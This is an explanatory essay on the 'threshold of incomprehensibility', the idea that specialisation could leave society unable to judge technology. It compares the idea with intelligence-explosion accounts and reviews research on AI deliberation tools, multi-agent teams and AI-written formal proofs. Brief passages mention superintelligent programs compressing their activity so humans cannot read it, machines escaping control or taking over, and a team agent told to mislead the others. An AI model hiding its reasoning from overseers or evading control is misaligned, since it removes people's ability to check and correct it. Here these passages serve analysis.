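The effect of a backlog on society depends on the rules. If the ministry must approve a product before anyone may sell it, as with new medicines, people wait longer for good products. If companies may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful, more and more products go on sale without any assessment. In either case the ministry can hire more assessors or examine the most dangerous products first, so the break need not be permanent.

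People can also lose a skill abruptly. Homer-Dixon quotes the economist Paul Romer, who pointed out that a person's skills are lost at death, whereas a blueprint or a scientific law survives. If only three people know how to combine the findings of several fields, and all of them retire without training a successor, a country can lose the ability within a few years. Something like this happened with Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers eventually learned to make it again, but they could test each batch. People who weigh ecological evidence against medical evidence can rarely test their conclusions in this way.

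### Whether the threshold lies in the past

The break may already have happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew so unpredictably that even geniuses could not forecast it. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and people's work, minds and surroundings changed completely. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast information-processing systems that used people as parts and kept expanding. Shalizi calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it fits many popular descriptions of a singularity well.

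If Shalizi is right, passing such a point did not end collective judgement. Since 1918, governments have eradicated smallpox, phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and taken lead out of petrol. A pessimist could answer that the same governments fought a second world war and built nuclear weapons, and that a few successes do not prove that they usually judge well. But the strong claim is that a technology's merits no longer affect the result, and the ozone treaty is hard to explain if that is true.

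*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same history: no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. This can take decades, as with leaded petrol, which the United States did not fully ban for ordinary cars until 1996, more than 70 years after it went on sale.

It is also unclear when the industrial break occurred, or whether there was a break at all. Yakovenko finds that population growth switched to a faster pattern around 1700, more than two centuries before Shalizi's end date. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* considers whether the revolution began a new kind of growth or continued a trend that had been accelerating all along.

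### How to detect a crossing

Researchers could test whether a society has crossed a threshold by using past decisions whose results are now known. Complaints about complexity cannot show this, since people have made them for centuries. The researchers could give panels disguised descriptions of two old technologies, with only the evidence available at the time, and ask which one did more harm. If panels were right 80% of the time about technologies from the 1950s and 65% about those from the 2000s, that would be evidence of a decline. A fall to about 50%, the same as guessing, would be evidence of a threshold if it persisted however much time and however many experts the researchers added.

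Countries often disagree about the same technology, so their actual decisions allow a rougher test. If collective judgement works at all, technologies that most countries approve should turn out better on average than those that most reject. If the difference disappeared over several decades, that would be the first direct evidence for the strong claim. The comparison would leave out technologies that every country rejects, because nobody would find out how they would have turned out.

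Delays would give an earlier warning. Yakovenko's method works for the ministry's queue, where 1/*W* falls to zero as arrivals approach ten a year. A regulator could plot the same figure for its own assessments to see whether it was falling towards zero or levelling off.

The time people take to discover harm is harder to interpret. Chemists needed about 40 years to realise that refrigerants threatened the ozone layer. A rise in the average delay could mean that judgement is getting worse, or that better instruments are revealing old and subtle damage that earlier generations would never have found.

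## How the idea differs from the intelligence explosion and other singularities

If researchers ran these tests and found that panels could no longer tell harmful technologies from useful ones, most people who write about "the singularity" would not recognise this as the event they had predicted. They expect superhuman minds to cause the singularity, although one of the first people to apply the word to technology did not mention such minds.

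### Von Neumann's crisis

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster. This change seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not say which of them used the word "singularity". His sentence contains nothing about thinking machines, nor the phrase "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", which Singularity Weblog's list links to von Neumann.

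Three pages later, Ulam reported that von Neumann regretted that no one person could have more than a passing knowledge of over a third of pure mathematics. Von Neumann had worked on logic, quantum theory, game theory and computing, so few people were better placed to judge this. However, Ulam did not connect the remark with the singularity.

Von Neumann (1955) had described the danger himself in *Can we survive technology?*, three years before the obituary. He blamed a coming crisis on a world that had become "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. He argued that faster machines and communications had allowed people to operate over larger areas, but that large undertakings still took nearly as long as before because human habits and reaction times set the pace. Expansion relieved the tensions that new technology caused, but it could do so only until the effects covered the whole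 Earth. His main example was nuclear war, in which even a minor invention might be decisive before the other side could counter it.

In von Neumann's account, the crisis comes from technology outgrowing the planet and its political institutions, and doesn't depend on technology being hard to understand. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes the closing passage of his essay, which offers only one safeguard, a long sequence of small, correct decisions. This advice assumes that people can still tell which decisions are correct. If the threshold argument is right, specialisation can take away that ability, which makes the crisis worse than von Neumann thought.

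### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the most common meaning of "singularity" today. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave a fuller argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
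2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) fills in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to design one more intelligent than itself. The same is true of the next machine, and so on. Chalmers adds that this will happen only if nothing stops the machines or their makers from using their abilities. A war could stop them, or people could decide that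 they don't want more intelligent machines.

Even if nothing intervenes, the improvements may run out. In an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement to a machine leads on average to *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is less than 1, the total number of improvements, including the first, is

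$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

If *k* is 0.9, the first improvement leads to nine more and the process stops. If *k* is 1.1, it continues until it meets some other limit, such as the laws of physics. Good's argument shows that a machine could improve on its own design, but not that *k* stays above 1.

Good's machine would surpass every specialist in the specialist's own field. The threshold argument, by contrast, assumes that nobody has expertise nearly that broad. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Somebody who feared the threshold might agree, because such a machine could combine the findings of geneticists, ecologists and epidemiologists, but people would then have to trust its answer without being able to check it.

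### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument but stressed how little people could know about what would follow. In his 1993 essay, he defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to work out the consequences of technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

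This resembles the threshold of incomprehensibility because people in both cases face something they cannot understand. But predicting is different from judging, and people who cannot predict the details can still know enough to make a decision. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player could still predict that it would win and sensibly decide not to bet against it.

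In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes in more detail how a society of superintelligent programs might become incomprehensible. As the programs sped up, human observers could at first record their activity and study it in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. The programs would also have reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

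The programs in Hutter's society presumably understand what they are doing, but humans are outside that society and do not. After a threshold of incomprehensibility, nobody would understand a technology as a whole. With the gene drive, for example, a geneticist would understand the genetics but not the ecology, and an ecologist the reverse.

Vinge also thought that people might reach the singularity by working together. His possible routes to superhuman intelligence included computers that "wake up", biological improvements to the brain, close links between people and machines, and large computer networks together with their users. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped one another on Usenet, an early discussion network. He also wanted researchers to build networks that would make teams more effective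 than their individual members. Vinge's singularity could therefore come from a group that combined its members' knowledge extraordinarily well, whereas the threshold argument is about groups that cannot combine it.

Vinge came closest to the idea of the threshold in a remark about von Neumann, who he thought had been talking about "normal progress". Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was referring to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age in which progress would end.

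Vinge seems to have regarded a glut of unabsorbed inventions as an anticlimax, but such inventions can do a lot of damage, as leaded petrol did. He could reply that progress levels off in Stent's golden age, so people have time to catch up with their inventions. This is a good reply, and it means that a glut produces a lasting threshold only if ordinary human researchers keep adding to it faster than people learn to judge the results.

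### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology helps to create more technology, so people who expect the future to change only as fast as the past will be surprised. The bold claim is that progress follows such smooth curves that forecasters can say when particular technologies will arrive.
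- **The event horizon.** The core claim is that minds more intelligent than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The bold claim is that nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it.
- **The intelligence explosion.** The core claim is that intelligence can improve intelligence. The bold claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one other, so machines race far beyond human ability.

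He pointed out that the bold claims conflict, although the core claims support one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that machines will not speed up their own development.

The threshold argument is compatible with the core claims of all three schools but doesn't follow from any of them. It is closest to accelerating change, because it depends on knowledge growing. But a society could change faster every year and still judge its technology well if people also became faster at combining what they know. If progress followed smooth curves, people might correctly predict when a technology would arrive and still have no idea whether to allow it.

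### Sandberg's longer list

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity". They include Yudkowsky's three schools, a phase transition to a new form of organisation, a point at which progress begins to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people consider plausible. Only two of the nine, the intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, clearly require superhuman intelligence.

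Sandberg's "prediction horizon" is a broader version of Vinge's wall, because it also covers unpredictability caused by rapid change. He describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which prices can become unpredictable. For example, farmers might decide how much to plant by looking at this year's price. Their harvest then determines next year's price, which determines the next planting. Prices settle down with some supply and demand curves but become chaotic with others, where any small error in the starting figures grows exponentially.

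If the error doubles every year, a forecast that starts 1% wrong will be 100% wrong after about 6.6 years. Measuring the starting price ten times as accurately extends that time by only about 3.3 years. Yet the market consists of one crop and two curves, and a student could understand it completely in an afternoon. A prediction horizon can therefore exist without specialisation, and ending specialisation would not remove it.

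In a "complexity disaster", growing complexity and interconnection bring greater rewards but also more instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. One of Sandberg's examples is a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so they grow faster and faster. Eventually they come up against a limit on resources and will collapse unless somebody finds an innovation that raises it. The time *T* before they need another one depends on the size of the city, *X*:

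$$T \propto \frac{1}{X^{\,\beta - 1}}$$

Here β, which is greater than 1, measures how steeply wealth and innovation rise with population. If β is 1.2, a city that grows tenfold has about 63% as long to find its next innovation as it did before.

This is the item on Sandberg's list that most resembles the threshold, since human minds are enough to cause it and success creates the problem. However, the city collapses because it runs out of innovations, and its citizens might fully understand why. The two dangers could still reinforce each other. A government that needed a new water source within five years would have less time to judge the proposals than one that had twenty years.

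The phase transition can begin much like the threshold but have a good outcome. In a metasystem transition, separate units combine into a larger whole, become more specialised and come to depend on it, as cells did when the first animals evolved. A liver cell does not understand the animal, but the animal can find food and avoid predators because its control systems improved as its cells specialised. If societies develop in the same way, specialisation could improve collective judgement even if no individual understands the whole.

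The comparison is encouraging, but animals had an advantage that societies lack. An enormous number of different bodies evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and most of the badly coordinated ones died. There are fewer than 200 countries, and many of their decisions about technology affect all of them at once.

### The main ideas compared

The table compares the threshold with the closest competing ideas. Vinge's wall and Sandberg's prediction horizon are in the same column, although only Vinge's wall requires superhuman minds.

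| | Threshold of incomprehensibility | Von Neumann's crisis | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Event or prediction horizon | Complexity disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Knowledge divided among specialists | Technology too powerful for a finite Earth | Technology that helps create technology | Machines that design better machines | Smarter minds, or rapid change | Growing interconnection |
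| What is lost | Judgement | Safety and control | The past as a guide | Control, unless the machines are docile | Prediction | Stability |
| Who loses it | Everyone, including experts | Nations | People who expect steady change | Humanity | Anyone less intelligent, or all forecasters | Cities and economies |
| Speed | Decades or centuries | Decades | Faster with each generation | Possibly days, possibly decades | Gradual or sudden | Slow build-up, then a crisis |
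| Superhuman minds needed? | No | No | No | Yes | In Vinge's version | No |
| Reversible? | Probably, by simplifying or reorganising | Uncertain | Progress could slow down | Probably not | Only if the cause disappears | Innovation can postpone it |
| Evidence that would count | Panels do no better than chance on past technologies | Small inventions upset the balance between nations | Long records of growth | Machines that speed up their own improvement | Forecasts that fail despite better data | Ever shorter intervals between crises |

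Evidence is much harder to collect for some of these ideas than for others. Sandberg notes that historical records of growth probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Researchers could test for a threshold by studying past decisions, but nobody has yet done so.

### Szabo's specialised machines

On his blog in 2011, the computer scientist Nick Szabo used specialisation to argue against the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that modern economies depend on an extreme division of labour and that computers had developed in the same way. Engineers had mechanised arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each ability had its own period of very rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. He expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence soundly in the marketplace. He also expected each kind of growth to level off as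 it approached physical limits.

One reply is that companies now sell general-purpose AI models that write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. A more fundamental reply is that an explosion doesn't require a general machine. If one program designs chips, another designs factories and a third writes better versions of all three, they can improve one another, as specialised people do. Szabo is surely right that growth must level off eventually, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of what is physically possible. Growth could therefore take machines far beyond human ability before it stopped.

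If Szabo had been right, the division of labour that protected people from an intelligence explosion would also have brought them closer to the threshold, by making their technology harder to judge. An economy run by millions of machines, each specialised in one task, would be even harder for anyone to understand as a whole than an economy of human specialists.

### Schliesser's tower of Babel

The philosopher Eric Schliesser made a more direct comparison in his 2023 blog post on Millgram's argument about specialists. The philosopher William MacAskill and others worry that artificial general intelligence might take over and perhaps destroy humanity. Schliesser wrote that if Millgram is right, they "have it backwards", and society is more likely to "implode and disperse" by itself, like the builders of the tower of Babel, who could not finish their work once they no longer shared a language.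 He added that if society survived, specialisation would hamper coordination between AI systems as much as between people, and perhaps more.

Schliesser offered this as a suggestion that depends on Millgram's argument, and he gave no probabilities. The comparison with Babel also exaggerates the problem, because the builders lost their common language all at once. A geneticist and an ecologist can still talk in ordinary English and may have taken the same courses in statistics.

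Besides the simplified languages and shared methods discussed earlier, he himself mentioned another possible reply, "arbitrage", which means profiting from differences between markets. When two fields grow apart, a method that is routine in one may be unknown in the other, and a researcher who carries it across can make a reputation quickly. Further specialisation creates more of these opportunities, so it gives some people a reason to reconnect the fields it separates. But a researcher can earn that reputation by importing a useful method, without working out what several fields together imply for a decision.

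His prediction about machines is weaker. People have to learn a field from the beginning, but engineers can copy an AI system that has already learned it. Thousands of copies would share a vocabulary and habits of reasoning, so they would not need to invent a common language. They would also share blind spots, which might make it harder for them to notice their mistakes.

Schliesser treats the two dangers as alternatives, but mutual incomprehension could make a machine takeover more likely. A government that cannot combine advice from computer scientists, economists and military officers may allow companies to build machines that nobody can control.

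### Whether it is a thesis or only a definition

Yudkowsky thought a thesis needs an argument, and he complained that many other definitions of the singularity had no separate premises and conclusions. His example came from the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology, whose FAQ once defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

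The threshold of incomprehensibility could fail this requirement. If it means the point after which people can't judge technology collectively, then the claim that collective judgement fails after the threshold is true by definition and provides no information about the world.

The definition is no longer circular if it refers only to individuals. The threshold is then the point after which no one person understands enough to judge a course of action, and the claim that groups fail too is separate. The six-step argument gives premises for that claim, and one can reject a premise without misunderstanding the definition, so the idea meets Yudkowsky's requirement.

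Having premises and a conclusion is a low standard, because bad arguments have them too. The premise that extends the argument from individuals to groups is false as a general rule. It holds better for decisions that a group cannot divide well among its members. A thesis limited to those decisions also has premises and a conclusion, but it does not predict a single turning point for society.

### Whether it is a singularity

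Eden (2016) proposes a stricter test in *The Singularity Controversy*. He concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity in this century share three features.

- Acceleration means that some quantity, such as intelligence or economic output, grows at an increasing pace. The threshold argument can meet this condition if the stock of knowledge does so.
- Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which might last a few hours or several decades. The argument would meet this condition if the strong claim were true, but nobody has shown that it is.
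- Superintelligence means minds far beyond the human level. The argument does not meet this condition, because ordinary specialists are supposed to be enough.

Eden and his co-authors left superintelligence out of an earlier definition, published in 2013, but he explains in a footnote that they took it to be implied. He requires all three features. The physicist Eric Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break in history, so Eden treats Chaisson's theory as an argument against the singularity.

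The best argument for calling the threshold a singularity is that Eden's test would exclude von Neumann's use of the term. Eden traces the term to Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann and calls this the "canonical definition", but that definition does not involve superintelligence, and Vinge thought von Neumann meant normal progress. Chalmers also recognises a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. Several of the nine meanings Sandberg lists are no closer to Good's intelligence explosion than the threshold is.

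However, a word's meaning depends on how people use it now. Chalmers considers the intelligence explosion to be the core sense of "singularity", and most readers who see the word will expect to read about machines. Sandberg says the word has also led people to assume that the idea involves something becoming infinite, and to dismiss it as physically impossible. Calling the threshold a singularity would therefore invite objections to claims that the threshold argument doesn't make.

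The threshold of incomprehensibility is distinct from an intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. A small laboratory could build Good's machine in a society that still judged most of its technology well. Specialists could also lose the ability to judge technology collectively even if there were no computers. The idea is closest to von Neumann's crisis and to the complexity disaster, but neither requires people to lose this ability.

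It is clearer not to call the threshold of incomprehensibility a singularity, because it needs a different remedy from an intelligence explosion. A government that feared an intelligence explosion might limit how powerful AI systems could become. That would not help a health ministry that had good reports from a geneticist, an ecologist and an epidemiologist but nobody who could put them together.

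## Whether AI restores general understanding or deepens its loss

A health ministry with three good reports and nobody to combine them could now give all three to an AI system. Language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, can process material on genetics, ecology and epidemiology together. The second premise of the threshold argument, that one person can learn only so much in a lifetime, does not apply to them. But the ministry would still have to judge the system's answer.

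### AI as generalist and translator

In October 2026 OpenAI published manuscripts by a single unreleased AI model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Few mathematicians could even understand them all.

A model with this range could check the work of different specialists against each other, which nobody did for the mortgage analysts before 2008. A ministry could have it compare the ecologist's report with the geneticist's and list every assumption on which they differ. Some items might be mistaken, but the ministry can ask the two experts about each one, so a mistake would waste only an hour of their time. Asking the model whether to release the mosquitoes is much riskier, because a mistake in that answer might go unnoticed.

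AI could also help laypeople question experts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses an "expert on tap" that would answer people's questions during a public deliberation, using vetted documents or a web search. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) describes an experiment in which citizens read a shared briefing on an unfamiliar planning project, then question one AI persona about the facts and another that helps them reflect. A minister could prepare for a meeting with a toxicologist in the same way. But if she asks the model which of a rival expert's objections are fatal, the model becomes another expert she has to judge. The usual ways a novice judges experts are not much help with a model, because models write fluently whether or not they are right.

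### The Habermas Machine and later experiments

Most experiments on AI and public decisions have tested whether it helps people discuss a question, which is easier to measure than whether they reach the right answer. The best known tested the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group of up to five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and returns the most popular statements. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

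More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. However, people can agree on something false, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the design deliberately set aside the quality of participants' information to focus on combining their opinions fairly. If all five members of a group have the same misconception about mosquitoes, the machine may well report it as common ground.

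The statements also become harder to check as groups grow. A reader can compare a statement with five opinions, but probably wouldn't notice if a summary of 1,000 opinions included a view that nobody had expressed. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and finally combining the ten results. That takes 111 steps, each short enough for a person to inspect. But if one resident at every table raises the same worry and each table's statement omits it, the final statement will omit a worry that 100 people raised.

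An AI that only asks questions avoids some of these problems. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three ways of preparing for a three-person discussion of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the 391 discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments.

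Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone made people less confident that they understood the policy, as in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, but their discussions were no better. Discovering one's own ignorance seems to do little by itself to improve a discussion. The scores don't show whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

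AI can also make deliberation cheaper. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that automatically manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet participants. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a randomised trial in Finland, people's opinions shifted by similar amounts whether they met in person or by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. A government could therefore hold something like the Danish consensus conferences far more often.

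AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. One response is to let AI agents take part on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped to divide an AI-safety budget in three ways: they joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent that had interviewed them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. They preferred sending an agent to leaving the decision to the single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves.

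Agents may not represent people equally well. In 5,947 further deliberations with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. A skilled user could therefore gain influence without having better reasons.

A government also cannot replace the public with a simulation. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of real survey respondents and had them deliberate. The simulated citizens often changed their minds, but neither their initial opinions nor the changes matched those of the real panel. Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to find arguments that people might have missed.

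An AI system can also make a decision more acceptable without improving it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other participants' experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected, considered the process more legitimate. This effect is welcome when the decision is sound, but after a bad decision it could make the people most likely to notice the mistake less likely to object.

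### AI-assisted writing and team size

If AI supplies knowledge that people used to get from colleagues, the growth in team size that Jones documented might slow or reverse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, looked for signs of this in 144,930 papers published in PLoS and Nature Portfolio journals between 2020 and 2025. They used each paper's wording to estimate how much of it a language model had substantially rewritten. Papers with higher estimates tended to have fewer authors, authors at earlier career stages, and more citations in their first year. The evidence for smaller teams was weaker in the Nature Portfolio journals.

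This is only an association, and the causation could run the other way, since a small team with nobody to polish its English has more reason to use AI. The scores can also reflect professional editing. Even if AI makes teams smaller, it may be replacing the colleague who drafted the introduction rather than the one who understood the statistics. Zhang and colleagues excluded single-author papers, so their results cannot show whether AI lets anyone work alone.

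### Teams of language models

A ministry that doesn't want to depend on one AI system could have several discuss a question. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested such teams on difficult questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Four different models gave their own answers, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. The teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. If that member were right 80% of the time, the team would be right between 47% and 75% of the time.

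The models' main difficulty was using expertise once they had found it. In one task, teams of models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to survivors of a yacht fire, and one member had the expert's reasoning. The teams did worse than that member even when their instructions identified the expert and urged them to defer. Human teams usually do as well as an expert they know about, but the models tended to compromise. If an expert correctly ranks an item first and three others rank it 13th, averaging the four rankings puts it tenth.

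Larger teams did worse because they diluted the expert's opinion further. But this dilution also meant that a member told to mislead the others did little harm. The strongest models in these teams, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are at least a year old, so newer ones may be better at deferring to experts.

These results complicate Fuerstein's advice that experts should talk before they vote. Talking helps if a specialist learns a fact that changes her answer, but does harm if she gives up a correct answer to be agreeable. In List's scheme, each panel settles its own question, so nobody outside it can bargain over the answer. A ministry using several AI systems would probably do better to divide the work among them this way than to let them reach a consensus about everything.

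### The same advice for everybody

AI advice can also make researchers think alike. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated scientists trying to solve a problem made up of many either-or choices, such as which software to use in a search for drugs and how to run the trials. The value of each choice depends on some of the others. For example, new software might help a team that tests drugs in hospitals but mislead one that tests them in villages where few patients take every dose. Each simulated scientist understands only some of the choices and can experiment with those, copy a successful colleague or ask an AI.

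An AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only when the choices it advised on were nearly independent of the rest and scientists relied on it only moderately. Otherwise, they settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that divided easily, whereas advice tailored to each team's situation helped in a much wider range of cases. To get tailored advice, however, teams have to record local details that they often know only from experience.

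The simulation cannot show how often real scientists are in the harmful situation. But a gene-drive release is poorly suited to uniform advice, because so many of its risks depend on the same estimate of suppression. And if 20 health ministries consult the same model, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one opinion.

### Whether AI can explain its advice

In his 2023 post on Millgram's book, Schliesser added that the problem was probably accelerating. Millgram wrote just before the great advances in machine learning, and people increasingly rely on machines whose workings they cannot follow, at least while the machines are running. A language model's answers come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no specialists can read those numbers the way one ecologist reads another's argument.

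Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that part of this difficulty is permanent. For example, a program might decide on a mortgage by combining 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 with their weights is accurate but useless, while one that lists only the two most important is clear but omits 98 facts that might have changed the decision. He concludes that advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations.

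This is true of explanations that have to be completely accurate, but people don't require complete accuracy of one another. A cardiologist cannot list everything that influenced her diagnosis either. People can also test a program in a way they cannot test her, by changing one fact at a time and running it again. A ministry could alter the estimate of mosquito suppression in its reports and see whether the model's recommendation changed. It would learn what the advice depended on, but not whether it was good.

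### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Mathematics is the clearest example of results arriving faster than people can absorb them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once. If a specialist needed a month to understand each one, getting through them all would take 60 years. The next day the company withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

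None of those three came with computer-checkable code, but about 45% of the manuscripts did, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step, which lets mathematicians be certain of a result even if none of them understands it.

Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing how somebody found those factors. Checking a formal proof is similar but takes many steps. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and checking it requires only the rule and the lines it refers to. A computer can therefore confirm a million steps in turn. Understanding a proof requires an overview, including which idea makes it work and where else that idea might apply, and checking the steps does not provide this by itself.

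OpenAI produced such a result when it proved that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up", meaning that they become infinite in a finite time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that the Lean version leaves little doubt about the result, although the proof in ordinary language is "mostly incomprehensible". Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system at the company Axiom that has taken about 24 hours to produce a checked proof of an open problem, after which mathematicians write an academic explanation.

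### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the checker itself works. It cannot tell whether the statement is what people meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when *n* is 3 or more. A programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem as written is false. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too weak can have a perfectly valid proof.

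People can leave the proof to a machine, but somebody still has to understand the statement being proved, and checking that statement can be a large job. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Axiom's system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

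The checker can have faults too. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check, and AI systems became good at finding bugs in it during 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that users can now run a proof through several separately written kernels, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof that one of these kernels is consistent. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the compiler works. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to use this kernel in November 2026 to check a new AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

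Computer proof checking has made mathematicians less dependent on one another's word. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof assistant Lean lets people who have never met rely on one another's work. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor says that anyone in the field with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers.

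People can also come to understand results that AI has produced. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians learned from the results and built on them. But they call most of the write-ups in the October release "impenetrable", and fear that a race to formalise everything would fill libraries with code that nobody uses.

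### Decisions without a checker

Most decisions about technology could not use a proof checker because they lack agreed axioms. Nobody can write a formal statement that a gene drive will do no serious harm until people agree on what counts as serious harm. Even then, logic cannot supply the facts about wetlands that determine whether a competitor will fill the mosquito's niche. A checker could test whether a ministry's conclusion follows from its panels' answers, and so expose a contradiction like the one in List's example of air pollution, but it would have to assume that those answers were true. A formal check of the AAA ratings before 2008 could have confirmed the arithmetic without testing the assumption about house prices.

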